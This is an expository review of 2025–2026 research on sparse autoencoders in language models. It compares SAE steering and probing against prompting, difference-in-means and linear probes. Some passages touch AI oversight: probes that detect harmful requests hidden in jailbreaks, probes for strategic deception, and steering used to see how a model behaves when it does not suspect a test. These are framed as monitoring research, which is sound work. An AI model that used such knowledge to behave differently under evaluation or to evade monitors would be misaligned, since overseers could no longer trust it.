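An answer with no zero among its ratings scores at least 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at least four in five of the answers steered with SAEs failed completely on at least one criterion. But difference-in-means was not much better, and linear probes were worse than SAEs. The gap between SAEs and the other methods that find a direction with little compute was small compared with the gap between all of them and prompting.

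The results for detection were different. Difference-in-means was best on average, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and linear probes were almost level with it. SAE latents scored 0.70 when chosen by their labels and 0.92 when chosen with labelled examples. A classifier that used only word counts from the text, and nothing from inside the model, scored 0.91.

Comparing the two SAE variants gives a first hint about what went wrong. Latents chosen using labelled examples detected the concepts much better than latents chosen by their automatic labels, so many of the automatic labels must have been poor guides to what their latents detect. However, the latents chosen using labelled examples were no better for steering.

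### Latents that detect and latents that steer

A Neuronpedia label describes the text that activates a latent, but a steering test depends on how the latent affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the text that activates a latent usually doesn't match its effect on the output, and that AxBench had included many latents that could not have steered the model.

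Their method first multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token predictions, and lists the 20 tokens with the highest resulting scores. The researchers then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up sharply, and check whether any of the 20 tokens has become a likely continuation. The latent's output score is the change in (1 − r/V) × p, where p and r are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The calculation takes about one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. A separate input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also on the list.

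Few of the Gemma 2 latents that Arad and colleagues sampled had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. For example, one latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it had no effect at first, then made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it led the model to continue "She saw a" with a description of a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

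Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B on AxBench's concepts using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement that makes SAEs comparable with supervised methods. Only part of the improvement came from the filter, because their run without it scored 0.293 and 0.387, already far above the original AxBench results. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

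The rest came from differences in the test. Arad and colleagues sampled new instructions, because the original ones were not public, and used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise a score but never lower it. For example, one answer might have the concept but ignore the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, while another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Each answer scores 0 on its own, but averaging their ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2, even though neither answer did what it should.

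The comparison used the scores Wu and colleagues had published for the other methods, without these changes. Those scores also covered all the concepts, while the filtered SAEs were scored only on concepts whose latents passed the filter. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that SAEs had caught up with supervised methods, though the paper makes a good case that a latent's effect on the output matters for steering.

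Later work supports the distinction between detecting and steering. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe both what activates a latent and what the latent promotes. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions had different meanings in 70.7% of cases. The paper's example is a latent that responds to cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined the latents with the strongest statistical association with a task. The association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering with the latent, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

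The output score may not be the best way to find latents that steer well. On AxBench, Liu and colleagues' agent chose better latents for steering than the output-score filter did. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds latents that are missed when only those with the highest statistical scores are selected. The added latents split off from the same concept as the top-scoring ones and often steer about as well.

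### Better labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users had tagged each post by topic. They matched these tags to latents in two layers of Gemma 2 9B by checking how well each latent's activity predicted the tag. They left out tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

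They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, trying 20 values with 20 instructions each. They say Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents, but AxBench describes choosing a strength for each concept, using five instructions. If that description is right, the real difference is that they tuned the strengths more carefully than Wu and colleagues did.

On several forums, the relabelled latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, and roughly three times as high as SAEs had in the original test. One of the two layers had not been used to develop the method. Prompting was still clearly better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone. This means the relabelled latents usually brought in the right topic, but lost points by making the answer less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering controlled damage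 to the model, and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

As a check, they also steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were about as low as in AxBench, so a more generous test is unlikely to explain the improvement. They also gave the latents chosen by their method their old Neuronpedia labels back. These latents still steered better than random ones, even when the researchers had not used the output score to choose them. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing better latents, not only from better labels.

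But the result does not show that an SAE can match LoRA under the same conditions. The LoRA score is from AxBench, where LoRA learned 500 arbitrary and sometimes obscure concepts from 72 positive examples each. The SAE score is for the 50 latents per forum that best matched a common topic. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler labels, and LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on them. They also did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs.

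The judge's scores are also open to doubt. With a latent for Spain turned up, the steered model wrote code with a Spanish comment and the message "Hola mundo", and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. The judge also gave 0 to a picture of a house made out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), which the model produced with a latent labelled "training" turned up. Such mistakes make scores too low for any method that introduces a concept indirectly. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate answers somewhat more generously than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

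### Readable latents and useful ones

Before 2025, researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how easily people or models could describe their latents. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested whether these evaluations predicted how well an SAE steers, which would make them a reasonable guide to usefulness. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE a description score from SAEBench and a steering score from AxBench's procedure.

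They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more describable SAE in every pair also steers better, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if the order is always reversed. They found a τ of 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more describable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token, and there was no clear relationship among the densest. Jørgensen and Hansen had wondered whether AxBench put SAEs at a disadvantage by using fairly dense ones, but sparsity made little difference to steering in their own tests.

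Many latents hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues next looked for ones with a larger effect. They increased the activation of one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Among the latents that caused large changes, they kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
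|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These results are better evidence for selecting latents by their effect than the scores Arad and colleagues reported, because all three rows come from one set-up. The new method beat the output score by 13% to 41%. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% is larger because it expresses the difference as a share of the unselected score. Picking the best group by its steering score probably makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. Even so, its score of 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B is far below what AxBench reported for fine-tuning or prompting, though AxBench tested other concepts.

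After selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. Among latents that can steer at all, description scores barely help predict which SAE will steer best. Wang and colleagues limit this conclusion to automated description scores and to steering, and they still expect readable latents to be useful for tasks such as filtering training data.

### Labels, supervision and prompts

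AxBench measured a dictionary together with its automatic labels and a simple rule for choosing a latent. The replies agree that this did not measure the best an SAE can do. Anyone who searched Neuronpedia for a concept in early 2025 and used the matching latent was relying on the same combination, so the result fairly described SAEs as people could then use them. But it understated how well the dictionary's directions can steer, since some of them steer several times better than the average.

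Filtering latents by output score or by confidence needs no labels, which preserves the main attraction of SAEs, but it works partly by dropping concepts. If the only latent for a concept has no effect on the output, the filter removes it and the user has nothing to steer with. With difference-in-means or fine-tuning, the user can attempt any concept for which someone can write examples.

Relabelling with tagged posts gives up more of SAEs' original advantage, their ability to find concepts that nobody has labelled. Someone who has labelled data can train a steering direction from it directly. With AxBench's 144 examples, ReFT-r1 reached 0.630 at layer 20, about the level of the relabelled SAEs. Some of the advantage remains, because the SAE itself still learns without labels and one collection of tagged posts can label many latents at once. Someone who wants to know what a latent means also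 uses labels for a different purpose than someone who only wants to steer.

With enough labelled data, latents can outperform a prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, published in November, Morise (2026) had models write a question that would deepen a discussion, and steered them towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. The method records how often each latent is active on 10,000 to 16,000 example questions of the desired kind. It then chooses and weights latents that should move the model's activity towards that pattern, while limiting how far the activity departs from that on ordinary questions.

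On Gemma 2 9B with 100 latents, this method produced the right kind of question more often than prompting did for five of the seven kinds. This shows that prompting can be beaten on a task with subtle, overlapping categories. However, the scores are the best over many strengths, and the only baselines were prompting and one other SAE-based method. An ordinary difference-in-means direction computed from the same thousands of examples might have done as well, so the study doesn't show that beating prompting requires an SAE.

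AxBench's task is close to ideal for prompting, because a model trained to follow instructions can easily mention baseball in every answer when asked. Steering's lower score does not show that a direction in the model fails to represent baseball. Wu and colleagues argued for steering because users can get around prompts with jailbreaks and because neither prompting nor fine-tuning is interpretable. However, the benchmark does not measure resistance to jailbreaks or interpretability.

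Steering is more likely to be worth using where an instruction fails or would defeat its own purpose. Benchify apparently tried better prompts before turning to SAEs to stop its model from writing regular expressions. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test cannot just tell the model that it is not being tested, and Anthropic later used steering for this purpose with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AxBench has no tasks of this kind, and it tests whether a method can add a concept but not whether it can suppress one.

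## Detecting concepts across 113 datasets: the probing study of February 2025

AxBench tested detection on text that a language model had written for the purpose. A month later, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 datasets and several conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. Adding SAE probes to existing methods did not improve results on average. Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope.

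### Why probing seemed a fair test

Researchers have no full list of a model's concepts to check latents against, so Kantamneni and colleagues argued that a useful SAE should improve results on a practical task that is hard to fake. The few earlier successes, such as the study of regular expressions, each covered a single case. Probing provides many test cases and already has practical uses, such as finding out whether a model represents a statement as true.

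The researchers did not expect SAEs to help when there was plenty of clean data, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. The case for SAEs is stronger when data is scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 numbers, so with 20 labelled examples, many linear rules separate the two classes perfectly but do badly on new text. If the SAE has a latent for the concept, limiting the probe to a few latents leaves far fewer of these bad rules. Wrong labels should also do less harm, because a probe that relies on one latent for ungrammatical text cannot easily fit a mislabelled sentence.

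### The datasets and the four conditions

Each dataset poses a yes-or-no classification task on texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Some tasks are simple, such as determining whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Harder ones involve determining whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a passage. The researchers wanted a wide range of difficult tasks to avoid testing SAEs only where SAEs were likely to do well.

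For each text, the researchers took the activation on the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes did best on average. They trained five ordinary classifiers on these activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

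They began with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, then made the task harder in four ways:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Number of training examples | 2 to 1,024 |
| Class imbalance | Share of positive examples | 5% to 95% |
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped | 0% to 50% |
| Covariate shift | Kind of text in the test set | 8 datasets |

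Covariate shift is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) test. For three of the eight datasets, the researchers changed the language of the test texts. For another three, they changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, more extreme versions of a grammar task and a logic task.

### Choosing a method before seeing the test scores

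The researchers call their main comparison the "quiver of arrows". Each method is an arrow, and the question is whether an archer with one more kind of arrow shoots better. For each dataset, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the five ordinary methods and score each on validation data, which is separate from both the training examples and the test set. (With very little data, the validation examples come from repeatedly splitting the training set.)
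2. Choose the method with the highest validation score and record its AUROC on the test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the five methods and choose again in the same way.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If the second choice is still an ordinary method, the difference is zero. The average difference over all datasets measures how much a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available.

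Counting the datasets on which an SAE probe gets the higher test score can be misleading, because some wins are luck. Suppose a linear probe and an SAE probe are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance moves each test score up or down by 0.02. The SAE probe will win on a quarter of datasets. Taking the better test score each time gives an average of 0.81, so SAEs appear to add 0.01. But getting that gain would require knowing the test scores in advance. Choosing between the probes on separate validation data gives an average of 0.80, the same as using the linear probe alone. Counting wins also ignores how large the losses are.

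The procedure could make SAEs look worse than they are, because each extra SAE probe is another chance for a method to do well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also compared SAE probes directly with ordinary ones, and the SAE probes still did worse on average.

### No average gain in any condition

With balanced classes and plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. Probes worked better when the SAEs were less sparse and when each probe used more latents, which fits the idea that lost information made them worse.

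SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any training size or class ratio, although the researchers had hoped they would help when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. The procedure still chose them on up to 40 datasets. With only a few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. This may have made SAEs look somewhat worse at the smallest sizes, where a tie is weak evidence of which method is better.

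Under label noise or covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so the selection procedure does not work. For these conditions, the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. SAE probes outperformed logistic regression on many datasets with noisy labels but gave no average improvement, and they often generalised worse to new kinds of text. The results for the first three conditions were similar on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of SAEs.

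The "living room" dataset shows one way an SAE probe can fail on new text. The best latent, which responds to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary test examples but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. When they used GPT-4o to translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude had worked in several languages, so not every SAE has this problem. Kantamneni and Engels had earlier attributed similar failures to Gemma Scope's mostly English training data.

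The researchers also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in performance on shifted data. On three of the shifted datasets, OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on two of the datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had lowered it by much more. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, yet that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French text.

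### Three apparent wins

SAEs looked more promising as a way to inspect datasets, including CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that responds to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and in many of these cases the label seemed to be wrong. For example, the latent was active on "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote contradicted the label for 25% of them. That figure depends on the models' judgments, which Kantamneni and Engels had found to change with the wording of the prompt.

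Logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels also found mislabelled sentences, such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep," so the problem could be found without an SAE. But the SAE did better on the sentences where the majority vote contradicted the label. There, the single latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which clearly beat logistic regression. However, any classifier that follows the original labels less closely has an advantage on these sentences. The three methods were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse than the other two on sentences whose labels were right.

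In the second case, a single latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. It mostly responded to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describes a check without an SAE that Nanda suggested. They ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it was most active. It also responded mainly to punctuation.

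The SAE was still easier to use for this, because Neuronpedia already shows which texts activate each latent. It may also reveal more, since a linear probe combines all its cues into one direction, and a misleading cue that is only the second or third strongest may not stand out. But the automatic descriptions were not always reliable. The punctuation latent's description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so someone who read only that would have missed the problem.

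The third case concerned probes that use a whole text. The last token may carry little information about something in the middle of a long message. One solution is max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across all tokens and trains the probe on those values. This raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%.

But the pooled SAE probes could use every token, and the ordinary probes only one. Max-pooling does not work well on raw activations, because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to use:

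score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where a = softmax(x₁ · q, x₂ · q, …)

Here xₜ is the activation on token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The learned vector v measures the evidence for the concept on each token. When the researchers chose between last-token and pooled probes for both the SAE and baseline methods, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

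The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets but lists results for 46, and these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The stronger baseline removed more than half of the SAE wins, but the remaining four are too few to say much about the datasets on which pooled SAE probes are still useful.

### How the authors changed their minds

A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels had published some of this work in a post that reached the opposite conclusion, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* The post reported a two-week project on more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat ordinary methods 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. When a large share of the labels was wrong, they did better on more than 60% of datasets. The post called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but Kantamneni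 and Engels later changed its title and added a note reversing that conclusion.

The earlier figures counted how often SAE probes won, without measuring by how much. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few training examples. The researchers also chose the SAE that most often beat the baselines on test data, though they used test data to pick the best ordinary method too. For the very noisy datasets, they later tried to choose between the two kinds of probe using validation data and could not reliably find the better one. They concluded that they had probably been right by chance.

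Subhash and Josh said they repeatedly saw a promising SAE improvement disappear once they worked hard on a baseline. The paper recommends putting as much effort into the baseline as into the new method. It presents its findings as one careful data point and does not reject SAEs altogether. The two lead authors still thought the best case for SAEs was exploring data, and suggested that SAEs might win a test in which people had to do a lot of interpretability work in a short time. They considered long-term work on better SAEs reasonable, as long as researchers did not mistake its promise for evidence that current SAEs are useful.

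### Results on other data

Part of the earlier optimism came from work that Anthropic researchers presented as preliminary. In October 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes on synthetic data to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Max-pooled SAE probes did about as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly better, when tested on other synthetic data. The raw-activation probes did slightly better on a dataset of human-written requests.

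The SAE probe had its largest advantage on requests written in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. The reverse happened with "living room". One difference is that this SAE was trained largely on biology text, while Gemma Scope's SAEs were general-purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that the Anthropic study used a single task and that its pooled baseline was weak because it took the maximum of each number in the raw activation across tokens. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had themselves suggested that learned pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

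Their most distinctive result was a misleading cue in the synthetic data, which associated instructions about academic formatting with harmless requests. One SAE latent responded to these instructions. When the researchers added three of them to 300 harmful requests, both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe classified almost all of the requests as harmless. Polite phrases found by examining the raw-activation probe's largest weights had far less effect. So the SAE helped to find a flaw in both classifiers. But the comparison did not include running the whole linear probe over ordinary text, the check that later revealed the punctuation cue.

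OpenAI researchers also got better results with SAEs. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 500,000 latents to detect harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token probes on raw activations at all three tasks when given enough training data, but generalised worse in two of four tests on a different language or format. Tillman and Mossing did not try a probe with learned pooling. They preferred a method without an SAE, in which they asked the model whether the passage contained, say, harassment, and trained an ordinary probe on the activation after the question. This method needed fewer labelled examples and generalised better, but required extra computation for each passage.

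The clearest success for SAE probes came from the interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese technology company Rakuten. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues describe classifiers that find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. To protect customers, they trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the personal information in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, including probes with learned attention, and Rakuten began using them.

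Raw-activation probes outperformed SAE probes on English-only synthetic data, although SAE probes still generally coped better with wrong labels, even in English. A small language model fine-tuned by the team for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE probes, and more matches when partial ones counted. Goodfire argues that probes are still easier to extend, because a company can add a new one without retraining the others.

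Nguyen and colleagues were surprised by the result and offered several possible explanations. The gap between synthetic and real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Their SAE was smaller relative to the model, which could mean less feature splitting, and their probes classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts. They did not establish which differences mattered. They also cited *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from Apollo Research, as a case where SAE probes generalised less well than probes on raw activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same for harmful requests.

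These results can all be correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that studies of SAE classifiers differ in how they pool tokens, which latents they select, which classifier they train and what they compare it with. SAE probes have done best when the evidence is spread over many tokens or when the training data differs from the text they are later used on, though results in the second case are mixed. A company with either problem has reason to try an SAE probe, as long as it also tries an attention probe and a fine-tuned model.

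### Would a better SAE do better?

A reader of Subhash and Josh's post objected that even a perfect SAE might lose this kind of test. The model may not represent "this headline was on the front page" as a direction, or may do so only at a layer other than the one the researchers used. Or the concept may combine so many simpler ones that a probe with 16 latents cannot capture it, while an ordinary probe can still do fairly well by adding up thousands of weak clues. A respondent in the same discussion accepted that using one layer for every task somewhat favoured ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. The respondent also agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover unknown concepts. But even if SAEs capture the model's concepts, they are less useful in practice if those are not the concepts people need to detect.

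An experiment on artificial data separates these possibilities. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known concepts and tested how well classifiers could tell when each of the 4,096 most common ones was active. An SAE that had learned the right directions, and when to activate them, would be nearly perfect at this. The best SAE design tested averaged an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. Because every task matches a true concept, this shortfall must come from the SAEs. However, the probes learned from 2 million activations, so the experiment doesn't test how the methods compare when data is scarce.

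The 113 datasets have since become a standard test of new SAEs as part of SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found this test the most reliable of the six SAEBench measures it examined. Repeating the test on one SAE with different random seeds changed the accuracy by only about 0.2%. The test distinguished SAEs of very different designs well, but variants of a single design poorly.

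In their probing study, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduced a design that first applies a learned linear transformation to the activation, then uses the same direction both to detect a latent and to rebuild the activation. On 36 other classification tasks from SAEBench, this design beat the older SAEs in the paper's comparison on Gemma 2 2B.

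On the 113 datasets, with balanced classes and ample data, the new SAE design brought only a marginal improvement. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the objections from the 2025 study. Their results do not support this, and they did not test the new design with scarce data, noisy labels or shifted text. In one comparison on the 113 datasets, at layer 20 with 40 active latents, an earlier-generation Matryoshka SAE did better than the new design.

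## Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test and its decision of March 2025

While Kantamneni and colleagues worked on their 113 datasets, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a single safety task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in an informal post that SAE probes had done worse than an ordinary linear probe, and announced that the team would put less work into SAEs.

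### Why the team wanted a practical task

Smith and colleagues had doubts about SAEs before they ran the experiment. Anyone who typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia would see latents that did not quite fit a clear explanation. The team thought current SAEs were far from finding a model's true concepts, and were not sure that such concepts exist. An imperfect tool could still be valuable, for example if it helped researchers discover that a model was only pretending to share its developers' goals. But nobody could tell whether work on SAEs was making progress toward such uses.

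The team argued that if SAEs will eventually help with such ambitious tasks, they should already make something possible that is hard to do without them. So the team looked for a downstream task, one that people can state and score without reference to interpretability. The task had to matter to people outside the field, and the team wanted one where SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage. Coming close to a strong baseline would have been encouraging if SAEs worked in a clearly different way, and even a failure would provide a test for future SAEs.

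This argument assumes that usefulness grows gradually. A dictionary that has most of the concepts a task requires might not help until it has the rest, so an early failure does not rule out success later, though it makes a large investment harder to justify in the meantime.

The team tested how well probes generalise to new kinds of text. As in the study of 113 datasets, the hope was that a sparse SAE probe, limited to a few latents for concepts such as danger or violence, would be less likely than a linear probe to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar prompts, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones.

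### Harmful prompts and prompts that only look harmful

The probes had to detect whether the user's intent was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. A harmful request inside a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) counted as harmful even if the model complied. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests for testing models, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For the OOD test, the researchers used AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, an internal set of chats, and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse because they sound toxic.

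The team then made both classes harder to recognise. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, most of which asked the model to play a role. They also put harmful-looking text inside instructions that made it innocuous, such as a request to count its words. Two of the jailbreaks and two of the innocuous instructions appeared only in the OOD test, and the team tended to keep the weaker jailbreaks for training to make the test harder. The resulting dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

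All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Taking the highest value across the prompt (max-pooling) generally worked best, but using only the values at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. The researchers suspect that the model gathers information about the whole prompt at that marker, which could explain why max-pooling helped SAE probes less here than in Anthropic's study of biological weapons requests.

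### The linear probe's near-perfect score

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the OOD test. The best single latent from Gemma Scope did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Probes that used more latents, up to 50, did better. With five or more latents they came close to the linear probe, and with about 20 they were nearly perfect on new prompts similar to the training examples. But they did distinctly worse on the OOD test, where the linear probe's score barely fell. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

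One possible reason was that Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on conversations. Google DeepMind had trained even the SAEs for its chat models on general text formatted as user prompts, without model replies, so they might lack latents for concepts specific to chat. The researchers therefore continued training them on real chats. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent performed nearly as well as the probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chats was no better. Resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts did not noticeably help, and neither did adding the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data.

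The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. On prompts similar to the training data, performance fell by less than 0.003. On the OOD test, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. Assuming these figures are differences in AUROC, using the original SAEs lowered the score from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe would then rank a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about once in 20 pairs, instead of once in 1,000.

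Each comparison tests a different way an SAE could fail:

| Probe | What it tests | Result on the OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on activations | Whether the model holds the information in a form that a linear rule can use | About 0.999 |
| Linear, on reconstructions | Whether the SAE keeps that information anywhere | Lower by 0.048, or 0.039 after fine-tuning |
| 2 to 50 latents | Whether a few latents together hold it | Worse than the linear probe, despite near-perfect scores on familiar prompts |
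| One latent | Whether a single latent matches the concept | Worse, but close in some cases after fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning closed about half the gap for sparse probes but reduced the loss from reconstruction by only a fifth. It seems to have helped mainly by concentrating the information in fewer latents rather than by preserving more of it. The team warned that its measurements were noisy, so small differences between kinds of fine-tuning mean little.

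### A latent for question marks

SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by treating every question as harmless, and would then have missed a harmful request phrased as a question. The team removed this difference and others, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before the main comparison.

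Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, which would otherwise presumably have learned the same false cues and generalised worse. The final scores therefore understate what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks without an SAE, unless they had read the data by hand. They also accepted that a simpler method might have worked, since Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar flaw by running a linear probe over general text.

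The SAE and the probe can belong to different models. Because the flaw is in the data, a developer could look for it with Gemma 2 and its free SAEs, then train a linear probe to monitor a larger model that has no SAEs.

### Four explanations, and which of them count against SAEs

Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern found only in the particular training examples, so it fails even on new prompts of the same kind. A spurious correlation, like the one with question marks, holds throughout the original data but not elsewhere, while true signal holds on other data too. The SAE probes were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind, so noise cannot explain their failure on other kinds. They must have relied more on spurious correlations than the linear probe did, and the team suggested four possible reasons.

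Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case, a sparse probe would fail even with a perfect SAE, because no small set of latents would be enough. This is the only one of the four explanations that would count against SAEs in principle, and even then the SAE might be describing the model correctly, but in terms that are inconvenient for this task. The team also considered whether "harmful intent" is a vague category that depends on who labels the examples, but then the linear probe's strong performance on other people's datasets would be surprising.

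Two other explanations concern the quality of current SAEs. The SAEs may represent the relevant concepts badly, or they may lack some of them, which would force the probe to approximate the missing ones with other latents. The experiment gives some support to both explanations, since the reconstructions lost useful information and training the SAEs on chats helped. Better SAEs might fix these problems.

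The last explanation is that an SAE may represent spurious correlations as cleanly as the true signal. A model surely represents question marks, so a perfect dictionary should have a latent for them, and a probe limited to a few latents might well use that one. If this is what happened, the mistake was predicting that sparse probes would generalise better. A person could correct such a probe by removing latents unrelated to harm. The team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, which helped both kinds of probe.

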